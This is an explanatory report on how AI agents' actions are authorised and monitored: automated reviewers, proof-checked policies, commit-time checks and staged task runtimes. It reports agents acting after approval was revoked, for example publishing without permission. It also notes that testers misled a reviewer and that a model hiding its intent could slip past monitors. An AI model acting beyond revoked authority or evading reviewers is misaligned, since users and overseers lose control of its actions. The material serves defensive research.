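| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most actions other than reading, project edits and those a rule settles | Requests to leave the sandbox, and outside tools that require approval |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, the project's written instructions and most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
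| What it does not read | The agent's explanations and most tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or ten of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | The user approves actions personally | The agent's turn ends with a warning |

OpenAI's reviewer can read tool results, so it could see that the consultant's ticket purchase had failed and stop the email to her client. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. But anything an attacker has planted in the tool results could mislead it, and so could the agent's account of what it is doing.

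A user can overrule a refusal for one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer receives the retry along with the user's decision, but may refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of block.

The sandbox is a natural boundary for coding agents, which do most of their work inside it, but an AI travel agent's important actions all happen outside. For other companies' tools, Codex uses the tool's labels or the user's settings to determine whether a call needs approval. Trofimov and Novikov found that many published tools have no labels. Suppliers can also get labels wrong, and calls to a mislabeled purchasing tool might never reach the reviewer unless the user had required approval for that tool.

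OpenAI does not present Auto-review as a guarantee. Its testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not approved. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

### Written rules checked by proof

A reviewer can also be a program that applies written rules. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. Their system, LeanGuard, sits between an agent and its tools and handles each call in three steps.

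It begins by taking a snapshot of the authoritative records, such as a shop's order database. From the snapshot it derives the facts that the policy needs, such as who owns an order and whether the order has shipped. Text in a tool's output never counts as a fact. Finally, it evaluates the rules and admits or refuses the call. For a policy P, the decision is

D_P(c) = allow ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ … ∨ p_k(c)) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ … ∧ r_m(c)) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ … ∧ ¬f_n(c)) ∧ ErrorFree_P(c)

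where c combines the proposed call, the facts and the history of earlier calls. The terms are

- **permits (p)**, which authorise a kind of action, and at least one must hold;
- **requirements (r)**, which must all hold;
- **forbids (f)**, none of which may hold; and
- **ErrorFree**, which fails if the rules need a fact that is missing or malformed.

For the consultant's flight, a permit might allow ticket purchases in her name if the fare is refundable, the price is under $600 and she has confirmed the purchase. A forbid could block a second ticket for the same trip. If the airline's record had no entry for refunds, LeanGuard would refuse the purchase, whereas a language model might guess from the fare's name whether the ticket was refundable.

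Rules can also depend on the agent's earlier actions. A policy may require the agent to have looked up a booking before changing it, or allow a change only once. LeanGuard records each admitted call before the tool runs, so an agent whose purchase times out cannot buy a second ticket while it is unknown whether the first purchase went through.

Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the checker, LeanGuard, admits satisfies a separate logical definition of the policy. The computer checks this proof when someone builds the policy, and LeanGuard then decides on each purchase by ordinary calculation, without a new proof. The guarantee depends on accurate records and on every consequential call passing through LeanGuard.

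The researchers tested LeanGuard on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Agents made at least 33 calls forbidden by the policy without it and none with it. The zero follows from the proof, since the same policy defined a forbidden call. The reasons for the refusals are more informative. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed, and 268 involved records that did not belong to the customer.

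Someone has to write the rules, and the three policies took 45 rules and 583 lines of code for 43 tools. A language model drafted them, and people corrected the drafts. The proof doesn't catch mistakes in the rules themselves. LeanGuard also checks only tool calls, so it would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from giving Jake Moffatt a wrong answer about refunds.

After refusing a call, LeanGuard can return the rule that the call broke and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. Sankar and colleagues also built a tool that searches for a small change that would make the call acceptable and proves that the policy allows the changed call. They tested it on 252 calls that were refused because of faulty values, and it repaired 88, typically in two milliseconds. In 18 of the repairs, the customer would pay for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The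 policy allows that, but a customer who wanted to use up her certificate might object. Agents do not yet receive these repairs while they work.

### Do the user's words cover this action?

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as general. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

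The company partly addresses this by reducing how often consent matters. Its configuration guide separates "hard" blocks, which no user request can lift, from "soft" ones, which the user can lift by describing the exact action. Sending private data to outsiders is hard-blocked by default. The classifier does not have to interpret the user's words in such cases, but a user with a good reason to send the data must leave auto mode or send it herself.

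The classifier also has to interpret prohibitions. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", it should block deployment until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent believes she has finished reviewing. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find such restrictions, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If that removes her sentence, the classifier may stop enforcing the restriction. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

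When an agent delegates work to another agent, the helper receives its instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so anything the first agent invented looks like something the user asked for. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the helper starts, while the user's real words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the helper's actions and final report.

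If the customer confirms on a screen outside the agent's control, LeanGuard does not have to guess whether she consented. Her confirmation applies to one exact proposal and works once. If she consents in conversation instead, someone or something has to turn her words into a record, and the proof does not cover that step. In the customer-service tests, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly.

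The question is harder for travel than for coding. Anthropic's strict rule about the agent's own choices suits a case in which a user said "cancel my job" and an agent picked the computing job with the closest name, because that job might have been someone else's. But the consultant asked her agent to reserve a hotel, which requires the agent to choose one. The strict rule would make the reviewer refuse every hotel the agent found, while a looser rule would give it no basis in her request for refusing a room at $900 a night. A better model could guess her budget more accurately, but the agent would still be spending her money based on a guess.

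Anthropic itself leaves some decisions to people. It recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Users can also require an approval prompt for particular commands while auto mode handles the rest. These rules match how a command begins, so a rule for "git push" won't apply to the same operation if the agent puts an option between the two words.

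Claude Duet, an assistant for small-business owners that Anthropic introduced on October 21, uses the same classifier as Claude Code. It can read and draft without asking. But according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, it shows the user each action and waits for consent before sending a message, making a payment, signing a document or deleting anything. It will not trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves.

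## The view that the executing service should check authority at the last moment

An agent may wait for its user's consent, as Claude Duet does, but the user's decision, the facts or the request can still change before the action takes effect. The same is true when the agent relies on a signed mandate or an automated reviewer's decision. Some designers therefore want the executing service, here the airline's reservation system, to check the agent's authority in the same step that issues the ticket.

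Proponents of this view argue that any earlier approval can lapse or turn out to cover a different action. Tsipursky's *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* describes a hypothetical employee who uses a face scan to approve an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and the shipping address.

An approval can also go stale without anyone withdrawing it. In a test in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session reads a protected file and queues a change for approval. A second session gets its own approval and saves a newer version of the file. When the system releases the first approval, the first session can overwrite the newer version. A signature would not prevent this because, as *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out, an approval can be authentic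 and still out of date.

Checking again just before the action narrows the gap but does not close it. Even if software compares two versions and finds that they match, a change can still arrive before it writes. To prevent this, the comparison and the write must form one atomic operation, meaning that nothing can happen between them. Only the system that owns the record can provide this. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which tracks a user's changing instructions on the agent's side, acknowledges that its final check cannot rule out a change before the service's write.

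### Five kinds of evidence

Santos-Grueiro calls his version of this check commit-time authorization. The service carries out an action only if, at that instant, at least one complete justification for it is valid. A justification contains up to five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What must be true | For the consultant's flight | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers this exact action | She approved this ticket at $580 and has not withdrawn her approval | The service that records her approvals |
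| Premises | The outside facts behind the approval still hold | The fare is still refundable | The airline |
| Dependencies | Every step that must come first has finished | Her office has signed off on the travel budget | Her office |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The flight, date, passenger and amount are the same | The airline, from the request |
| Eligibility | The task may still act | She has not cancelled the errand | The company that runs the agent |

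The binding includes facts that appear in the request, such as the amount, while premises are facts that the approver assumed, such as the refund terms. A service's policy can leave out premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't matter, but it must always require a grant and a binding.

Let x = (σ, c), where σ is the current state of the official records and c is the exact action. A justification J = (g, P, O, b, e) contains a grant, premises, dependencies (written O, for obligations), a binding and eligibility. It is valid when

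Valid(x, J) ≡ Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The last five conditions are the rows of the table. The first three concern the justification as a whole:

- **Shape** means that J contains each required kind of evidence exactly once.
- **Trusted** means that each piece comes, with a valid signature, from someone the policy accepts for that kind of evidence.
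- **Coherent** means that every piece names J, so they all belong to the same justification.

If 𝒞 is the set of justifications that come with the request, the service may act when

CTA(x, 𝒞) ≡ ∃J ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid(x, J)

One valid justification is enough, even if others have failed. If the consultant and her assistant both approved the flight and the assistant then changes his mind, the airline can still sell the ticket on the consultant's approval.

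Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, sits in front of the service. It verifies the signatures, looks up the current facts and selects a complete justification. That result is provisional, so the service checks authority again as it makes the change.

### Two current facts that authorise nothing

A simpler design would test each kind of evidence separately and accept the request if every test passed. Santos-Grueiro shows how this can fail, using the example of a customer-service record whose version number rises with every edit.

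| Event | Record | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner approves a change | Version 7 | Live, for version 7 | |
| Someone edits the record | Version 8 | Live, for version 7 | |
| The owner approves the change again | Version 8 | Live, for version 7 | Live, for version 8 |
| The owner withdraws the second approval | Version 8 | Live, for version 7 | Withdrawn |

The agent now submits the change. A test for a grant succeeds because approval 3 is live. A separate test for a premise succeeds because approval 4 came with the true statement that the record is at version 8. Both facts are authentic and current, but no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake evidence pooling.

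Commit-time authorization tests each of the two justifications as a whole. The one for approval 3 fails because its premise refers to version 7, and the one for approval 4 fails because its grant no longer exists. Combining the valid half of each fails the Coherent condition because the pieces refer to different justifications.

The same thing could happen to the consultant. Suppose she approves a refundable fare, and the airline then makes it nonrefundable. She hurriedly approves it again, then reads the new terms and withdraws her second approval. If she never withdrew the first, a check that pools evidence could still allow the purchase of the nonrefundable ticket.

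Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean 4, which LeanGuard also uses, that an accepted justification always contains a live approval given for the current version. The proof assumes that the policy requires a premise, that issuers are honest and that each justification has a unique identifier. It addresses pooling, a possible mistake that he found only in cases he constructed himself and that no one has reported in a product.

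### When the approval and the resource belong to different companies

A company that records both the approval and the resource can lock both while it makes a change. If another company records the consultant's approval, the airline cannot lock it, so she can withdraw it after that company correctly reports it as live but before the airline issues the ticket.

Santos-Grueiro's answer is a short-lived reservation, which reserves authority and not a seat:

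1. CommitGate selects a complete justification and sends it to the approval service.
2. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation. This names the approval, the exact action, the versions of the policy and the resource, an expiry time and a number that works only once.
3. The executing service verifies the reservation. In a single operation, it marks the number as used and makes the change.

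If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the service can use the reservation at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to five milliseconds, that limit is 1.01 seconds.

The consultant cannot stop the purchase during that second. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, set to expire at tick 12. The owner withdrew the approval at tick 11, but the service still accepted the reservation through tick 12. To stop it sooner, the approval service would have to be able to revoke the reservation, or both services would have to coordinate the commit.

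A reservation that expires too soon blocks legitimate actions. When 16 workers shared one client program, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost no request finished within a 100-millisecond limit. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and over 95% of requests for separate records then finished in time. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the record version in the other reservations out of date.

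A system that uses reservations still needs a rule for what to do after a timeout. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes a related system, AID-Guard, that keeps a reservation open if its outcome is unclear. The agent can't try again until the service reports a final result or certifies that nothing happened.

The same paper also points out that a check on each action can block the next purchase after the consultant revokes her approval, but cannot show that no purchase is still pending. To confirm that, someone would have to trace every request that resulted from her approval, including those the agent passed to other agents or services.

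### A fare that changes after she approves it

Suppose the consultant approves a refundable fare of $580 at noon, the airline raises it to $640 at three, and the agent tries to buy it at six. Some booking systems already catch such changes. Duffel, which connects other companies' software to airlines, rejects a payment based on an out-of-date price with a "price_changed" error, according to its *Holding Orders and Paying Later*. If the airline has altered a held booking, the payer gets a "schedule_changed" error instead of paying for an unexpected itinerary.

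The check works because the payer has to state the amount and currency, which lets both Duffel and the airline verify the charge, according to Duffel's *You now have to confirm the 'amount' and 'currency'*. Booking.com has a similar check for hotels. Its developer guide *Pricing troubleshooting* describes a token that the buyer's software obtains with the final price and must use within 15 minutes. Booking.com doesn't guarantee the price or the room even within that time, and it returns an error if the price has changed.

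These checks cover the binding and some of the premises but not the grant. If the consultant cancels the trip at five and the fare is still $580, the airline will sell the ticket at six, because nothing in the request depends on her approval still being in force.

The error message can also lead to the wrong purchase. Duffel's *A new order creation error code* suggests that after a price change, the software may be able to fetch the new price and retry with it. That makes sense when a traveller is at the screen, but an AI agent that follows the advice will buy the $640 ticket. Under commit-time authorization, buying at $640 is a different action from buying at $580, so the old grant does not cover it and the agent has to go back to the consultant.

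She approves the higher fare or, more likely, a different flight. The approval service creates a reservation for that ticket at that price, and the airline uses up the reservation as it issues the ticket. If she had approved two flights at noon and the fare for the second had not changed, the agent could buy that one without asking.

On some fares, the airline holds the price until a stated time, which gives the consultant hours to decide and makes a price change less likely to interfere. Other holds reserve only the seat, and the price can still rise before she pays. Without a hold, she has less time, because an offer typically expires within 30 minutes, according to Duffel's *Offers*.

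### Approval failures in deployed products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products. A security advisory is a notice that describes a flaw and the version that fixes it. He set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each one had to involve an approval or similar permission and a lasting effect outside that permission's scope.

In 12 of the 17, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something broader than, or different from, what the user had approved or the approval screen had displayed. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed, for example after a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter.

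This is better support for requiring the action to match its approval exactly than for checking at the last moment. A binding test in the agent's own software could have caught many of the 12, but the five stale approvals needed a check against current facts. Most of the vendors' fixes check a single fact when the action runs.

The advisories do not show how often approvals fail, and 13 of them concern one product. *Approved Too Late* (2026) proposes a measure that could help, the approval-expiry rate. This is the share of actions that passed a correct check but fail when researchers check them again, unchanged, against the state recorded some steps later.

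### How agents respond when authority changes

Agents might notice that an approval has lapsed and stop without help from the service. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that made lasting changes to local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, and in others it received either a factual notice or a tool for looking up the current status.

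The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority, on services that did not check authority themselves. Claude Fable 5's provider refused some requests, so the model's figures cover only the runs that were answered.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
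| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, their tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14, an ordinary reading tool could have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine.

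The stronger models obeyed a notice almost every time, but most of them seldom checked for one. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. A notice can also come too late. In 12 of its 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, Qwen had already sent the final change together with the preparation step.

In a separate study, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol would both have been unreliable as the final checkpoint. The models had to commit or abort after the software told them whether the required facts still held. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions the software had flagged as invalid. GPT-5.6 Sol committed only four, but it also aborted all 54 valid actions. Its stated reason was that it needed to check again, which the study did not allow.

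Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and revoked the customer's permission just before the first change. Four of the models made the change in all their runs, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Putting the check in the service

LangChain's approval feature pauses an agent's tool call until a person approves it, then runs the call without checking whether the facts have changed. In 23 runs where the facts changed during the pause, agents made 28 changes without authority. In matched runs with CommitGate's adapter, the software blocked all 28. The four larger models then read the current state before trying again, and made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

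The service can also be too strict. All five models sometimes proposed two changes to one record in a single message, and the owner approved both while the record was at version 7. The first change moved the record to version 8, so the service refused the second, although an owner who approves two changes together may well want both. In other runs, the service refused actions because of an edit to a field that the agent had not read. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the whole record. In a separate test, tying approvals only to the facts that mattered allowed all nine legitimate actions that broader version counters had blocked.

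In a longer task, agents built on OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, had to fix two old bugs, test the fixes and publish them. After the agent had read the approval, the release owner revoked permission to publish to the live system without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published without authority in all 12 runs when the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, and in none of 12 when it also checked the permission. With the permission check, they published to a separately approved test system instead in 11 runs, as their instructions suggested, and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing.

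As in LeanGuard's tests, the zeros follow from the rule the service enforced. The more important results are that legitimate actions usually went through and refused agents often found a permitted alternative.

CommitGate added little delay compared with a simpler authoriser that used the same evidence. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to its own part of the check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. Putting the approval and resource services on separate machines added another 2.4 to 3.0 milliseconds. Those machines were in the same data-centre zone, so the check would take longer if an airline and an approval service were on different continents.

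### Boundary-state control

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* presents another check at the moment of execution. When someone or something approves an action, the system issues a code called a witness:

w = MAC_k(canon(a) ‖ canon(π(z)) ‖ n)

Here a is the action, z is the state at the time of approval, π picks out the facts that matter to the approval, such as who gave it and which policy applied, and n is a number that can be used only once. "Canon" puts the data in a standard form, ‖ joins the parts, and MAC_k computes a code from them using the secret key k. Just before the action takes effect, the service recalculates the code from the current action and facts, checks that the permission is still valid, and marks n as used.

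The paper evaluates a check by two measures:

- **Invalid-commit rate:** the probability that an action takes effect when the current state no longer authorises it.
- **Valid retention:** the probability that an action takes effect when the current state does authorise it.

The invalid-commit rate is the share of actions that have lost their authority but that the check still allows. A check that refuses everything has a perfect invalid-commit rate, so the share of still-authorized actions that the check allows is also needed. The false-block rate is one minus that share.

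A separate program made changes between approval and execution in 10,302 proposed actions. It left 5,899 valid and made 4,403 invalid. All four versions of the check let every valid action through but differed widely on the invalid ones.

| What the system checked | Invalid actions that took effect |
|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 4,403 (100%) |
| Only the action, at execution | 2,665 (60.5%) |
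| Only the state and authority, at execution | 1,719 (39.0%) |
| Action, state and authority together, at execution | 0 |

Boundary-state control did worse on a test suite from CONTINUITY, a competing system. The suite contained attacks on facts that the witness did not cover, such as where data had come from. Boundary-state control let all 700 legitimate actions through but also allowed 25% of the 2,560 attacks. CONTINUITY stopped them all, though the suite was its own. A reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's approach allowed 44.5% of the attacks, but he objects that it used a different policy and service from his.

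Boundary-state control also did not help against ordinary prompt injection. On 2,847 episodes from AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time with or without it. This is consistent with its purpose, which is to check whether an approved action is still approved, not whether the approval was wise. If the consultant approves the five o'clock flight by mistake, the purchase will still pass the airline's last check.

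### Goals that an agent sets for itself

An agent often changes its plan when something fails, and the new plan may rely on authority that has since changed. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested such recoveries in simulated services, including payments. Checking against the original permissions stopped none of 112 actions with outdated authority. Checking current authority at each sensitive step stopped all 112 and still allowed all 16 recoveries in which the authority was valid.

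But a series of authorised actions can add up to something the user never authorised. Suppose the consultant's agent is allowed to buy and cancel tickets. It buys one, then finds a better connection and decides to put her on that flight instead. If it buys the second ticket without cancelling the first, she pays for both, even though each purchase was authorised on its own.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat each new goal as something that needs authorisation. The user or a trusted service first approves a structured contract for the whole task, with its permitted sequences of actions, forbidden outcomes and limits on resources. When the agent proposes a subgoal, a separate program tests whether

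K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L

where K_new is every sequence of actions the subgoal could lead to, K_parent is what the agent could still do under the goal above it, L is the set of sequences the contract permits, and t is what the agent has done so far. The expression t⁻¹L means everything that may still follow t. The new goal can therefore only narrow what the agent may do.

The program also checks resources, unfinished obligations and the conditions for completing the goal. The permission it grants applies only to the current versions of the policy and the relevant facts. If either changes, the agent must get permission again. The program also checks every outside action again just before it takes effect.

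Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 pairs of workflows, each with a legitimate version and one in which the agent drifted from its task. Their system completed every legitimate version and stopped every drifted one. A simple list of allowed actions let the agent reach a forbidden outcome in 33 drifted versions. A stronger alternative, which considered whole sequences, prevented every forbidden outcome but still let 11 drifted workflows finish. Most of these expanded the agent's resources or used out-of-date permissions.

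The researchers built the workflows, and every possible action and outcome had to be on a finite list. Such a list may be easier to write for cloud services and databases than for travel. The consultant could write a contract that forbids buying two tickets for one trip, but not one that covers every way a journey can go wrong.

### Effects and facts outside the check

Like the approval queue, a check inside the service works only if the agent has no other route to the action. Santos-Grueiro assumes this in the proofs. An agent could avoid one airline's check by booking with another airline that has none. The check also cannot protect information in the request. A request to a hotel may reveal the consultant's travel dates, and refusing the booking would not undo that disclosure.

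Her email involves two companies. The mail server could verify that her approval is still valid and that the text is unchanged, but the airline knows whether the ticket exists. For a complete check, the airline would have to sign a statement that the mail server accepts.

The check also covers only the facts in the policy. In an example from *Matoi* (2026), an update to a support workflow that issues a refund adds an export of customer data but leaves the workflow's name unchanged. If the policy requires only a live approval for the named workflow, the service will run the export too. Adding more facts to the policy reduces this risk, but an unnecessary fact can block legitimate actions, as the unread field did in the LangChain tests.

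An early version of boundary-state control had a related flaw. It treated a change in the approval's internal identifier as a change of authority, so it blocked actions when the software had only regenerated an equivalent approval. The designers had to decide which facts defined the authority, and they could not derive that decision from a proof.

### Dishonest issuers and unwilling merchants

The reliability of signed evidence depends on the company that signs it. If an airline wrongly certifies a fare as refundable, the check allows the ticket purchase. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee does not cover dishonest issuers, and CommitGate accepted false reports of current evidence when he tested them. Taking the grant from one company and the premises from another limits what either can do alone, since the airline cannot invent the consultant's approval. But the consultant still depends on the airline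 for facts about its fares. A signed statement would help her in a dispute after the purchase.

Merchants also need a reason to make the check. An airline has good reason to reject an out-of-date price, because it might otherwise sell a seat too cheaply. It has less reason to ask whether the consultant still wants the ticket, because it keeps the money from a nonrefundable sale even if she has changed her mind. Terms like Target's, which treat an agent's purchases as the customer's own, weaken the incentive further. The risk of disputed card payments strengthens it, but only where the merchant would lose the dispute.

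The programming is easier than getting airlines, hotels and approval services to agree on whose signatures to accept and what each approval covers. Santos-Grueiro's connections to three test services took 90 to 101 lines of code each, on top of a shared base.

Until they do, a designer can put the check in the separate process that sends approved purchases to the airline. Just before sending a request, this process can confirm that the consultant's approval is still valid, and it can include the approved price in the request so that the airline refuses any other. The consultant still cannot stop the purchase once the request has been sent.

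## The view that effects should be held back until the whole task is checked

The process that confirms the consultant's approval before buying her ticket checks a single purchase. Approval screens, mandates and automated reviewers also mostly check one action at a time. Some designers think this is too narrow. They would let the agent work through the whole task while software holds back any action that would affect the outside world, then check all the held actions together before any take effect.

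Their main argument is that a series of steps can do harm even when each step looks harmless. Suppose the consultant's agent reads her calendar to find out when she can travel, sees a hospital appointment on Tuesday morning, and tells her client that she will arrive late because of it. She allowed the agent to read the calendar and to write to the client, and a reviewer who sees only the email cannot tell that the reason came from a private entry. Spending can go wrong in the same way. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that booked a flight and a hotel that each fit its budget but together exceeded it.

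Holding actions back also gives reviewers more than one chance to catch a mistake. The blogger miclchen argues in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that a monitor watching an agent in real time has to be both fast and accurate, because the damage is done once an action runs. If the action is still waiting in a queue, a later review can catch what the monitor missed. The consultant could also see the total price, the arrival time and the email on one screen, which is easier to judge than a series of separate requests.

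### A shadow copy, an outbox and a record of sources

*Cordon* treats the agent's whole task as one transaction. Its runtime intercepts every tool call and handles the task in five steps:

1. **It makes local changes in a copy.** When the agent edits or deletes a file, the change goes into a "shadow state". Later commands read from this copy, so the agent can build on its own work while the user's real files stay as they were.
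2. **It puts outward actions in an outbox.** An email or a request to another company waits there as a staged effect. The entry records the destination, the content, the authority for sending it and whether it has left.
3. **It records where each result came from.** If the agent summarises a file and uses the summary in a message, the runtime links the file to the summary and the summary to the message.
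4. **It validates the task.** The runtime checks the changes, the waiting actions, the links between results and the agent's authority together.
5. **It commits or aborts.** If the task passes, the runtime copies the approved changes into the real files and releases the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards the copy and cancels the actions still in the outbox.

The runtime can also hold one action for a person's approval, which covers only that action and destination for a limited time.

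For a task T, the condition for committing is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

C_t again stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time t. E is the set of outward actions, W the local writes and D the local deletions. A task may therefore commit only if it satisfies the current constraints and the runtime has not yet released any of its outward actions and can still reverse its local changes.

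A crash during the commit could leave the task half finished, so the runtime first writes a list of everything it is about to change or release. After a restart, it uses the list to complete the local changes or roll them back. It resends an action it may already have sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete.

The guarantees cover only actions that pass through the runtime. If a tool cannot describe its effects, the runtime either rejects the call or records that the effect was outside its control.

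### A secret that passes from a log to a message

The main example in *Cordon* is an agent that investigates a computer outage. It reads the application's logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message for the engineers' Slack channel. The logs contain an API key, a secret code that gives software access to a service.

Each step is reasonable on its own. An agent has to read logs to diagnose an outage, and the engineers expect a message. The problem is the path the information takes:

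log → summary → Slack message

The runtime has marked the log as containing a secret, so it treats the summary as derived from a secret and the message as a possible leak. Validation fails unless the agent has authority to send such material to that channel. The message is still in the outbox, so the runtime can cancel it.

The record of sources, unlike a filter on outgoing text, still works if the agent has encoded the key or split it up. It could also show where the "2:10 p.m." in the consultant's email came from.

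The drawback is that a strict rule would also stop a message that summarizes a log without including anything secret, or send it to a person for approval. If most of a company's logs contain keys, its engineers could face an approval request for nearly every outage report.

### Forty-five risky workflows

To test the runtime, the researchers built 45 workflows in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. They combined nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, including changes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. An agent with no protection carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adaptations of the existing defences stopped the action before it took effect in 14 workflows, detected it afterwards in five and missed it in 26, while *Cordon* intercepted it in all 45.

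The researchers wrote the workflows around risks that their system was designed to detect, and the same rules define both a valid commit and a violation in the tests. The perfect score therefore shows that the runtime enforces its rules, but not how many of the mistakes agents make in practice would break them. The researchers also compared each workflow with an adaptation of only one kind of defence, whereas a company might use several at once.

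In two of the cases the paper describes in detail, the harm comes from a single command rather than a sequence. In one, a routine-looking helper command secretly adds data to a file that controls remote logins. In the other, a cleanup command deletes a large number of files inside a folder it is allowed to use. Running either command in a copy of the system and inspecting the result would have revealed the problem. These cases support trying actions out before they take effect, but they don't show that the whole task has to be reviewed as a unit.

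Checking the task cost some time, mostly because of approvals. The table gives the average time per workflow, including the wait for approval.

| How the test handled approval requests | Average time | Requests across 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 25.55 seconds | 0 |
| Approved all | 31.35 seconds | 45 |
| Rejected risky actions | 23.64 seconds | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 seconds | 40 |

Without the approval wait, tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time than with no checks. Much of the reduction came from cutting risky tasks short, so a safe task may not run faster. The approval counts also show that people still take part in the decision, and someone who approves every request can release an action that the runtime had correctly held.

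Rollback worked well for local files. In 15 trials where an agent had made a bad change, the runtime undid it in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Restoring files with Git, a version-control system, took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, and none of the tasks could continue. A more thorough Git cleanup removed those differences, and 12 of the 15 tasks could then continue.

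The agent could still complete ordinary tasks with the runtime. On part of τ-bench, the customer-service test, its success rate was 90.0% with the runtime and 87.5% without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the rate was 100% in both cases.

### Holds, delayed messages and cancellations

Some actions can't wait until the end of the task. The consultant's agent can't tell her client when she will land until the airline has issued a ticket, which it can't do while the purchase request is held in an outbox.

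If the airline offers a hold, the agent can use it to secure a definite flight and arrival time before paying, and the hold lapses if the check fails. The agent can then prepare the hotel booking and the email, have the whole plan checked, pay for the flight and send the email last.

Many services already provide ways to hold messages back. miclchen suggests saving an email as a draft and entering a meeting as tentative. Sending can also be delayed, but the delay must last longer than the check. Gmail's "undo send" allows 30 seconds, which might be enough for an automated reviewer but not for a consultant in a meeting.

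*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out some actions immediately and delays others. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car for a holiday, then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately, because it can cancel them, and gives the agent the real confirmations. It holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

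Atomix also waits for earlier work on the same booking to finish before it commits. If another agent has changed a fact that the task relied on, the task aborts. In a test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have. This result depends on someone having correctly labelled email as irreversible.

In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks without leaving duplicates or unfinished changes, while most of the alternatives completed no more than two. Replaying the task from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent.

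### Cancelling in reverse order

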